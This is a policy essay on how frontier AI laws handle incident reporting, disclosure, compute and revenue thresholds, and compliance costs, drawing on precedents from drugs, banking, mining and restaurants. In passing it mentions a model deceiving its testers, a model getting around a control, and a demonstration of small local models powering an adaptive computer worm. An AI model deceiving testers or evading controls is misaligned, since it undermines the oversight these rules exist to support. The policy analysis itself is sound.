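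A large part of the complaint about the CIRCIA rule is that it overlaps with existing reporting requirements. *CIRCIA Harmonization* (Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy, 2026) describes how a single attack on a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) points out that the 72,000 defense contractors that make up the rule's largest sector-based group already report to the Department of Defense. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross answered that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (Federal News Network, 2026).

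AI developers could soon face overlapping reporting rules too. Information technology is one of the 16 sectors that the proposed rule covers, so a large developer would probably fall under it. If hackers stole a model's weights, the company might have to tell CISA within 72 hours and the EU's AI Office within five days. If the theft led to a death or injury, it would also have to tell offices in up to three states. Each report would take little work to write, but lawyers would have to check every definition in the first days, when the company most needs to stop the attack.

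CIRCIA sensibly exempts submitted reports from public-records requests and bars the government from using them as evidence in enforcement actions. As Poireault's sources explain, the protection does not cover the incident itself or what a company hands over in response to a subpoena. Companies can therefore describe an attack frankly, and the government can still investigate it.

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal AI rule that would require reports of "critical safety incidents". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis from the Institute for Security + Technology, compared that phrase with the one in CIRCIA, which still had no settled meaning four years after Congress passed the law. California, New York and Illinois avoided this problem by defining the incidents, though narrowly, in their statutes.

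### Missing reports and useless ones

Schemes that rely on reports receive too few of the important ones. In a 2006 review of 37 studies from 12 countries, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94 percent of harmful drug reactions went unreported. Doctors are busy, often aren't sure the drug is to blame, and gain nothing by reporting. Drug regulators still find the reports useful, because even a handful describing the same rare reaction can reveal a problem. But they cannot infer the number of injuries from the number of reports, and a rise in reports may only mean that doctors have become more diligent.

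Penalties for failing to report can also lead to too much reporting. The economist Előd Takáts analyzed the rule that banks must report suspicious transactions and can be fined for failing to report money laundering. When the fines are very high, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions they barely suspect, and investigators then struggle to find the important ones. Takáts compared this to crying wolf and suggested lower fines and even a fee for each report.

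The AI laws give developers some reason to report too much, because the fine for a missed incident can reach $1 million or more while an unnecessary report costs little. An office could handle many unnecessary reports if only a few companies were filing. Over-reporting would become a problem if lawmakers extended the duty to thousands of businesses that use AI, or if each company reported every odd chatbot response.

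How an agency asks its questions can also affect how useful the answers are. In November 2026 CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form that uses a common vocabulary for attackers' methods, so analysts can see when separate incidents belong to the same campaign. Mascellino reports that CISA drew on several years of feedback. There is no such vocabulary for AI incidents, and Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

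### Publishing safety records

Disclosure rules give outsiders information and rely on them to react. Researchers have measured both the benefits and the costs of only a few such rules. Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues (2017) studied one of them in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*. Since 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act has required mining companies that file with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The federal mine safety agency already published the same records online, so the rule only added another place where people would see them.

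Christensen and colleagues compared mines whose owners file with the SEC, which the new rule covered, with mines whose owners do not. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent at the covered mines relative to the others. Mines report their own injuries and could have lowered the count by reporting fewer, but government inspectors issue the citations, so the fall in both makes it more likely that the mines became safer. The researchers also found signs that investors reacted to the information, which would explain why publishing it a second time made a difference.

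Labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent, so a mine with a $50 million payroll would need roughly $450,000 of extra labor a year to produce as much as before. That is far more than it costs to copy a table into a financial report. Disclosure helped because it led companies to work more carefully, which was expensive. If a safety framework changes how an AI company behaves, that change will probably cost more than writing the framework.

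Restaurant hygiene grades were long a favorite example of a disclosure rule that worked. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade from their latest health inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent. Inspection scores rose, and customers began to respond to differences in hygiene.

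Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the question using more complete hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report. The 20 percent fall did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the southern part of the state shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades, so illness there was bound to fall as the outbreak ended. The same test found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

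This removes the main evidence that hygiene grades prevent illness, though it does not prove the grades are useless, and customers may still value knowing which kitchens are clean. A similar error could arise with AI disclosure laws, which legislators tend to pass after alarming incidents. If incidents then become rarer, people may credit the law for a return to normal.

### What carries over to frontier AI

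The rules that produced measurable benefits applied to harms that were frequent and easy to count. Frontier AI has far fewer incidents to count. Suppose a reporting or disclosure law reduced serious incidents by 13 percent, as the disclosure rule did for mine injuries. A simple before-and-after comparison would need about 870 incidents in the first period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance. If the industry had ten reportable incidents a year, the first period would last 87 years and the second about as long. Studies like those above are therefore unlikely to settle whether the AI laws work.

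Some features of the successful schemes are still easy to copy, and the AI laws already contain a few of them.

| Feature | Where it helped | In the AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for useful tips | Health-care fraud and the SEC's program | State laws offer protection, without rewards |
| A reporting office that does not punish | Aviation | Partly in California; Illinois also sends reports to its Attorney General |
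| Events that are easy to recognize | Automated-vehicle crashes | Clear for deaths and injuries, unclear for deception by a model |
| Outsiders who check the facts | Mines and restaurants | Illinois audits from 2028; the EU's AI Office can demand documents |
| Information placed where people will use it | Mine records in financial reports | Companies publish frameworks, mostly on their own websites |

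Even expensive reports would cost the AI industry little in total because there are so few developers. Khan puts the number of frontier labs at roughly five, compared with more than 300,000 organizations under CIRCIA. The government's costs would not shrink in proportion, since an office needs people who understand frontier models whether it receives two reports a year or 200. Several governments are now setting up such offices separately. Keeping an office staffed can also be hard. In September 2026, CISA was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

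Having few developers also makes confidentiality harder. NASA can publish an anonymous account of a pilot's mistake because thousands of pilots might have made it. But people in the industry who read an anonymous account of an unreleased model deceiving its testers could probably guess which of about five companies had built it. An AI version of the aviation scheme would need to share its lessons in more general terms, or only among developers that had agreed to keep them private.

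A confidential channel for reporting near misses would fill a gap in the state laws, which mostly ignore them. Developers could voluntarily report cases where a model got around a control without hurting anyone, and an office that cannot fine them could pass on the lessons. Wei and Heim note that the industries they studied often run several schemes side by side for different reporters. SB 53 already has a channel for reports from the public alongside its compulsory one, and protecting companies that report near misses would cost little beyond the staff to read the reports. Developers would have to trust that a frank report could not be used as evidence against them, a protection CIRCIA provides.

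People outside AI developers may also have information about harm. Wei and Heim point to pesticides, where doctors, farm workers, poison control centers and state governments each have some of the evidence and somewhere to report it. Hospitals and banks may notice that criminals are using a model before its developer does. But opening a scheme to everyone invites an overwhelming volume of reports, like the SEC receives, so mandatory reporting can stay narrow while a public channel only collects leads.

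Among AI rules, safety framework requirements least resemble their precedents in other industries. Inspectors grade restaurants and check mines for violations, whereas AI developers write their own frameworks and choose their own thresholds. Khan thinks that transparency is the easiest part of a federal AI law to set up, because companies and governments already have templates, but lists what a workable version would have to specify: which fields a report must contain, how often companies file it, where it goes, and who settles disputes over redactions. Khan would also have a regulator hold a complete, confidential copy so that officials could check what the public version omits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly draws on consumer products and energy to argue that governments should use industry's expertise while independently verifying its safety claims.

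These additions raise the cost of the rule, but without them readers can't tell whether a developer is careful or just writes well. Officials could also find out cheaply whether the rule is useful, without waiting for a statistical study, by recording whether another developer learned something new from each report and whether that developer changed anything as a result.

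## Rules that reach models which do not need them

It is easy to tell which companies a mining or airline safety rule should cover, but nobody knows in advance which AI models could cause a catastrophe. Lawmakers therefore rely on a proxy, a measurable trait that they expect to accompany danger. Every proxy leads to some over-inclusion, where a rule covers models or companies that don't pose the risk, and some under-inclusion, where it misses ones that do.

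### Compute, revenue and capability tests

The most common stand-in is training compute. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and the states set their threshold at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, explains why compute is an appealing measure. Models trained with more compute tend to do better across many tasks. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and outsiders can check it without seeing the company's secrets. Large training runs are also expensive, so the rule applies to companies with money.

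For a typical language model, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (weights) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, above the EU's threshold and below California's. Regulators can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, their running time and the share of that speed they achieved. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods agree to within a factor of two, which is good enough unless a model is close to a threshold.

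Training compute is a better indicator of how advanced a model was at its release than of how dangerous it is now. In mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The list included three video generators and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023 and since surpassed.

Compute thresholds also miss capable small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that OpenAI's o3-mini matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding only a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o3-mini was probably below even the EU's threshold. Reasoning models like these improve when they have more compute to work through an answer, but *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing regimes and found that they all count training compute but not the compute used to run a model. It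 also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on ways to build a frontier model while staying under a threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones.

Companies and regulators may also disagree about what compute to count. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that California includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the initial training. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count failed training runs, or the compute a company uses to generate artificial training data. If states answer differently, a model could exceed the threshold in one state but not in another, even if both set the same number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent way to check the figures companies report.

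California's stricter tier uses revenue as a proxy. A California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to avoid overburdening startups, and legislators later raised it to $500 million to answer opponents' concerns. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay but doesn't measure anything about its models. Because most duties also require a model above the compute threshold, the revenue test can only narrow the law, so it causes under-inclusion rather than over-inclusion. A startup with billions from investors and no product has almost no revenue but can still train a very large model. A fast-growing company also escapes the stricter tier for a while, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

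Capability tests come closest to measuring the danger, for example by checking whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use capability thresholds in their own frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. None of the state laws uses such thresholds to decide whom to cover. The EU act does cover models based on "high-impact capabilities", but it presumes a model has them if its training compute is above a set threshold, and the AI Office can also designate models below that threshold.

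Ball and Ramakrishnan give a good reason for this caution. A law that applies only once a developer has found a dangerous capability encourages the developer not to look, the same incentive that Anthropic found in its old safety policy. Researchers also disagree about which capabilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and a capability may first appear partway through training, when testing is hardest. And if a company must run the tests to learn whether the law covers it, developers of harmless models still bear much of the burden. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that cruder proxies such as compute, revenue and spending remain popular because they are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

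### How many models will pass the lines

Any fixed compute threshold will cover more models each year, and Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the world's total AI computing power, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

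| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 (state laws) | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar figures, projecting about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios from 60 to 500. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models. Erben and colleagues also used Epoch's data but got a far wider range for the EU's threshold, from 25 to 2,007 models between August 2025 and August 2026.

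Early evidence fits the lower figures. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts counted only a few models above 10^26, while Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of that year was seven. Kumar and Manning's method matched the past reasonably well, since the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 all fell within its 90 percent ranges.

The forecasts count models, and a law could cover more or fewer than they predict. They include models that companies release only in China and video generators that EU law may not treat as general-purpose. They leave out obscure models and companies that modify someone else's model. There are also far fewer developers than models, which matters when a duty applies once per company.

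The counts rise partly because computing gets cheaper. Epoch expects the amount of computing per dollar of hardware to grow by about 30% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million in five years, which many more companies could afford.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed to produce a given capability. Epoch reports estimates of this progress ranging from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today would then take about 1.7 × 10^25 in three years at the slow rate, and about 7 × 10^23 at the fast one. The same fixed threshold would therefore be too low for a regulator who wants to study only the most advanced models, and too high for one who worries about a particular ability, such as helping to build a weapon. Erben and colleagues ask the Commission to decide which of these aims it has.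 They note that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold over time, while limited staff and society's growing defenses against older models are reasons to raise it.

### What it costs to cover a harmless model

In its simplest form, the waste from over-inclusion is

W = n × c,

where n is the number of covered models that pose no special risk and c is the cost of compliance per model. Kumar and Manning's medians imply that about 48 new models will pass the EU's line in 2028. They expect about 15 models that year to use at least a tenth as much compute as the largest model. Suppose that only those 15 could be dangerous, which leaves 33 harmless ones. This is generous to critics of the threshold, since a model well behind the leaders in 2028 may still be able to do more than the best models of 2025.

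The costs here are invented for illustration. If the rule requires the developer to publish a document that costs $50,000 to prepare, the industry wastes 33 × $50,000, or $1.65 million, a year. If it requires three months of testing that costs $5 million, the waste is $165 million a year.

The testing bill is the smaller part of the heavy rule's cost, because the developer also has to wait and may give up. A fuller formula is

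W = n × (c + t × m) + a × v.

In this formula, n is the number of harmless models that developers still release, t is the delay in months, and m is the monthly benefit of having the new model instead of whatever people would otherwise use. The number of harmless models that developers abandon because of the rule is a, and v is what each would have been worth. Suppose m is $20 million, v is a year's worth of benefits, or $240 million, and developers abandon three of the 33 models.

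| | Publishing a document | Three months of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless models released | 33 | 30 |
| Direct cost | $1.65 million | $150 million |
| Cost of delay | None | $1.8 billion |
| Benefits forgone | None | $720 million |
| Total waste | $1.65 million | $2.67 billion |

The heavy rule wastes about 1,600 times as much as the light one, although both cover the same harmless models. The gap depends mostly on m, which could be much lower than $20 million, since people who can't yet use a second-rank model usually have good alternatives. But even if m were $1 million a month, the heavy rule would waste $276 million.

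The formula also gives the value of a more accurate threshold. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would spare about 14 of the 33 harmless models in 2028. This would save $700,000 under the light rule, which is hardly worth a long political fight, but about $1.1 billion under the heavy rule. A legislature can therefore tolerate a crude threshold if it requires only documents, but it would need a much more accurate one before requiring months of testing. Lawmakers run into trouble when they set a crude threshold for light duties and later attach heavier ones to it.

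Over-inclusion also leaves officials less time to study each model. Erben and colleagues warn that there could be more models than regulators can assess properly. They therefore recommend raising the EU's training-compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP and focusing on the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

### Covering companies instead of models

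Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build the most advanced models instead of trying to identify which models are dangerous. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration and take no position on what duties these companies should have.

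Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating AI developers is more like regulating banks than approving drugs. American regulators approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks as whole institutions because a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. At an AI developer, a spy might steal a valuable training method or a saboteur might disable an internal safety system, and no rule about the properties of a model would address either.

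Company-wide rules also avoid disputes about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune and combine existing models, so a duty to report on each new one would lead to arguments over whether an update qualifies. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capability it has found in any of its models. That would also mean fewer filings.

One weakness of the approach, which its proponents discuss, is that a company could split its research spending among subsidiaries to stay below $1 billion. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. Their reply is persuasive for large American companies but less so for a foreign developer that doesn't publish its accounts.

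They also argue that a spending threshold would need updating less often than a compute threshold. That may be true, but spending is changing fast too. In Epoch's median scenario, the hardware for the largest training run costs $200 billion by 2030, and if the rest of the industry grows at anything like that pace, many companies far from the frontier could pass $1 billion. Their sample definition of "covered" research, which refers to models that match "typical human cognition", would also invite many legal disputes.

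A company-wide rule can still waste money on a company's harmless models. Little is lost if a large developer's yearly report mentions some of them, but requiring an outside audit before every major decision would bring back the cost of delaying harmless products. Costs stay low when a rule both covers few companies and imposes light duties.

SB 53 already combines model-based and company-based regulation. A model above the compute threshold brings a company under the law, and duties such as the safety framework and the reporting channel then apply to the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this kind of design a sensible intermediate step.

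### Adjustable thresholds and exemptions

Another fix, which Winter and Bullock recommend, is to let an agency change which models a rule covers. An earlier version of California's SB 53 allowed the Attorney General to adjust definitions by regulation, but legislators removed that power in order to reduce opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes every year, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains, and the legislature decides whether to make them. ARI thinks this could work in California, which passes hundreds of bills a year, but not in Congress. It wants any federal law to give an agency authority to decide which models and developers are covered.

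The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes updating it when necessary as a statutory duty, but by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The change could matter a good deal to France's Mistral, whose two models on Epoch's mid-2025 list both fell between 10^25 and 10^26. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the existing threshold within months. The delay is partly defensible, because companies planning expensive training runs want to know which rules will apply.

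A formula could adjust the compute threshold automatically. Kumar and Manning examined a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend, although the 90 percent range runs from 6 to 35. This would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but the regulator would need to know how much compute the largest model used, which companies often keep secret. Also, if one company trained a model with 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival's new model at 9 × 10^26 would become exempt even though it was no safer than before.

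Regulators can also exempt individual models. In the EU, a developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. Bertuzzi reported in 2025 that Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, was among the experts who wanted both a revised threshold and a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk.

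An exemption helps only if proving that a model is safe costs less than complying. If the proof takes $1 million of testing, a developer would write a $50,000 document rather than seek an exemption, but would apply for one to avoid $5 million of tests and a three-month delay. Exemptions therefore make burdensome rules less wasteful but do almost nothing for light ones. They also bring back the problems of capability tests, because the company chooses what to look for and has a strong incentive to find nothing. The word "exceptionally" suggests that EU officials should grant few exemptions, which limits both abuse and savings.

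### Models outside every threshold

Raising thresholds reduces waste but may leave out models that do harm. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the act already misses much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download and run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf by browsing the web or controlling a computer. The danger from an agent depends heavily on what it can access, which training compute doesn't measure.

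Matias and Zhang would judge risk by a system's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which people deploy it. They also want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain. Once a company publishes a model's weights, others can run it on their own machines, and the developer may never learn that something went wrong. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research center, instead proposes a test based on how widely people use a model. This could cover a small but popular model that spreads a bias to millions of users, but not a rarely used one that powers a worm.

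The worm was a demonstration, not an attack, so it proves that small models can be dangerous but not how often they will be. Including them in the present laws would not necessarily help. The harm from under-inclusion is the number of dangerous models a rule leaves out, multiplied by the damage it would have prevented for each. A safety framework published by a small developer would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded its open model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that risky models may spread beyond the largest companies, and say they have no very good answer. They doubt that strict limits on possessing models would work without close international coordination, and would rather spend heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

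Rules on how AI is used can also be far more over-inclusive than any compute threshold. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the post.

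The calculation also changes because n now counts businesses. If 100,000 businesses that use AI agents each spent $2,000 a year on paperwork, the total would be $200 million, more than the direct cost of testing all 33 harmless models in the earlier example. A narrower rule would cover only agents that can move money or control other computers without a person's approval, and would require a report only after serious harm. Most businesses would then have nothing to file in a normal year, though they would still have to find out whether the rule applied to them.

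## Compliance costs and smaller developers

The earlier examples used invented compliance costs, partly because few people have tried to estimate the real ones. California's legislative analysts estimated only what the state would spend. The best-known estimates for companies cover the EU's requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring tools, and apply poorly to frontier models.

### What governments expect to spend

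California's Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025). The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff, including lawyers, analysts and IT specialists, who would handle incident reports and enforce the law. The department said it could not do this work within its existing budget.

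The estimate leaves out most of the cost of whistleblower protection. The committee's analyst called the Labor Commissioner's likely costs "unknown but potentially significant", because they depend on how many employees bring cases. Courts would have to hear those cases at about $1,000 per courtroom hour, so a ten-day trial with six hours of hearings a day would cost $60,000. The analysis also includes $2.5 million for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that legislators put in the same bill but that is unrelated to its safety duties.

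The $2 million figure also applies to an earlier version of the bill. In August 2025, when the committee assessed it, SB 53 required developers to send incident reports to the Attorney General and, from 2030, to hire auditors every year. Legislators then redirected the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and dropped the audits. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the final version but repeats the Department of Justice's figures and gives none for the Office of Emergency Services.

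New York's amended RAISE Act (State Senate, *S. 8828*) lets the Department of Financial Services charge large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the scheme, rather than leaving it to taxpayers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that neither California's law nor earlier versions of New York's bill had such a charge.

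The clause imposing the charge doesn't specify how to calculate the shares, which matters most to the smallest company that has to pay. Suppose the office costs $2 million a year and five developers with combined revenue of $50 billion share the bill. Equal shares would be $400,000 each, but if the department split the bill in proportion to revenue, a developer with $500 million in revenue would pay $20,000.

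Taxpayers may still pay for some of New York's enforcement. The new office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Two months later, the state's Attorney General announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). The charge on developers covers the cost of administering the RAISE Act, so it probably won't cover all of that unit's work.

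Heavier regulation needs a much larger staff. California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot initiative to create an AI safety commission, which would certify frontier companies every year and could delay some expansions of their models' capabilities. The office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, at least ten times the Department of Justice's estimate for SB 53. Companies would cover this mainly through registration fees and yearly charges of up to 0.5 percent of their California revenue. A federal draft bill discussed in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* would give the government's AI testing center $100 million a year.

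### What companies might pay

Neither California analysis estimates what developers will spend. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, told legislators that the bill would put "no burden on smaller companies" and ask little of large ones beyond what they already did. That is almost right. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue still have to publish a short report on each model and report incidents, but few companies of that size train such models. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter, called the RAISE Act's burdens "unworkable", but it addressed the original bill, which was stricter than the law New York enacted.

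*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2022), prepared for the European Commission, estimated that meeting five requirements for a high-risk AI system would cost about €29,000 a year, or 17 percent of an assumed system cost of €170,000. The Commission's own 2021 proposal gave lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together make 5 to 9 percent of the same system cost.

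The two EU AI Act requirements most like the frontier laws' transparency duties are among the cheaper ones. SQ Magazine's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Statistics* (2026) lists €4,390 a year for documentation and record-keeping and €3,627 for providing information. Human oversight costs €7,764, almost as much as the two combined.

Critics of the EU's act arrived at much larger totals. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), by the think tank Center for Data Innovation, started from the Commission's assessment and concluded that the act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and €31 billion over five years. The estimate left out the cost of AI investments that companies would abandon, so the think tank said the true cost would be higher.

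Part of the disagreement is about how many systems the rules cover. The Center for Data Innovation argued that the EU's AI Act would treat sectors making up more than a third of the non-financial economy as high-risk, while the Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI systems to qualify. These figures measure different things, because a hospital can be in a high-risk sector and still use most of its AI for scheduling and billing. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the Commission's study, objected in 2021 that people were applying the study's 17 percent compliance cost estimate to all AI investment. It had assumed that a tenth of systems would bear the cost, so even at 17 percent the rules would add only 1.7 percent to total AI investment. It added that the 17 percent applies only to companies that do none of the required work already.

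The other dispute concerns quality management systems, the documented procedures a company uses to check its own work. Setting one up costs hundreds of thousands of euros. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) reports that its analyst, Ben Mueller, counted this cost, while Commission staff called this "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had such procedures. That assumption is reasonable for a medical device maker but much less so for a startup.

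If a startup does have to build such a system, the cost is serious. The Center for Data Innovation estimated that a small business with one high-risk product would pay up to €400,000. An EU official told Tech Monitor that this claim was false because it confused the supporting study with the Commission's own assessment. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, calculated that an expense of this size would cut profits by 40 percent at an average small or medium-sized European company, with €10 million in turnover and a 10 percent profit margin.

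The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the European Commission's study added up compliance costs but did not examine whether small firms would suffer more, how much of the cost companies would pass on to consumers, or whether regulation would increase consumers' trust. Voss complained that the Commission had done worse with its privacy law, because it estimated what businesses would save from having one set of rules across Europe but not what they would pay to comply.

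None of these figures covers the EU's duties for the largest models, which lawmakers added after the Commission published its assessment, and there is no sensible way to use them to estimate the cost of those duties. For a model that cost $200 million to train, the 17 percent figure gives a compliance cost of $34 million a year, while the €29,000 figure gives roughly $30,000. These estimates differ by a factor of about a thousand because paperwork costs do not rise in proportion to training costs.

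Counting staff gives a more plausible, though still invented, figure. If a large developer needed six people at $250,000 each, $300,000 of outside legal advice and $200,000 for its internal reporting channel, the duties would cost it $2 million a year.

Safeguards can cost far more than reports. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that tighter security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". SB 53 does not require those particular measures, but a developer has to follow its own published framework, so the cost of any safeguard it promises there becomes partly a compliance cost.

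Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, suggest break-even calculations like the earlier ones when regulators cannot estimate a rule's benefits. If five large developers and the state each spent $2 million a year, the rules would need to bring $12 million in benefits a year to break even. If their only benefit were averting a $1 billion loss, they would break even at a 1.2 percent yearly chance of that loss. If they averted only a tenth of the loss, the chance would have to be 12 percent.

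### How fixed costs and exemptions interact

Writing a safety framework takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, so this fixed cost takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. The table applies the $2 million duty to companies of different sizes, then adds an exemption like California's, under which companies with revenue up to $500 million spend only $50,000 on a shorter report.

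| Annual revenue | Duty without an exemption | Duty with an exemption up to $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | 0.25% |
| $100 million | 2% | 0.05% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| $501 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |

Hardly any real company is in the position shown in the first row, where the duty takes 10 percent of revenue. A startup with $20 million in revenue is covered only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and according to SB 53's author, developers at that scale spend hundreds of millions of dollars. A $2 million duty adds 1 percent to the cost of a $200 million training run. That percentage is a better guide to what the startup can afford than its revenue, since investors pay for both training and compliance.

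The compute threshold protects most small companies from compliance costs, so the revenue exemption mainly helps startups with rich investors and few customers. The exemption will matter more as cheaper computing brings more companies past the threshold.

An exemption also creates a jump in compliance costs at the revenue threshold. In the table, a company whose revenue rises from $500 million to $501 million pays almost $2 million more a year. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it needs about $10 million in additional sales to cover that cost, so it has a reason to stay just below the threshold.

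French labor law shows that companies respond to such thresholds. Many of its duties begin when a firm reaches 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found unusually many firms just below that size and estimated that the duties acted like a 2.3 percent tax on labor. A frontier AI company has less reason to stay below a threshold, because a $2 million duty is small compared with what it hopes to earn. If its sales were doubling every year, it would add the necessary $10 million to its annual revenue in less than two weeks. The jump in costs would matter more if legislators attached expensive duties, such as months of outside testing, to the same threshold.

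New York's law counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A large company therefore can't qualify for the exemption for smaller developers by training its models in a small subsidiary. A startup can also lose its exemption when a large company buys it, although its new parent can pay the compliance costs.

### Evidence from privacy law

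Critics of AI regulation most often cite the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

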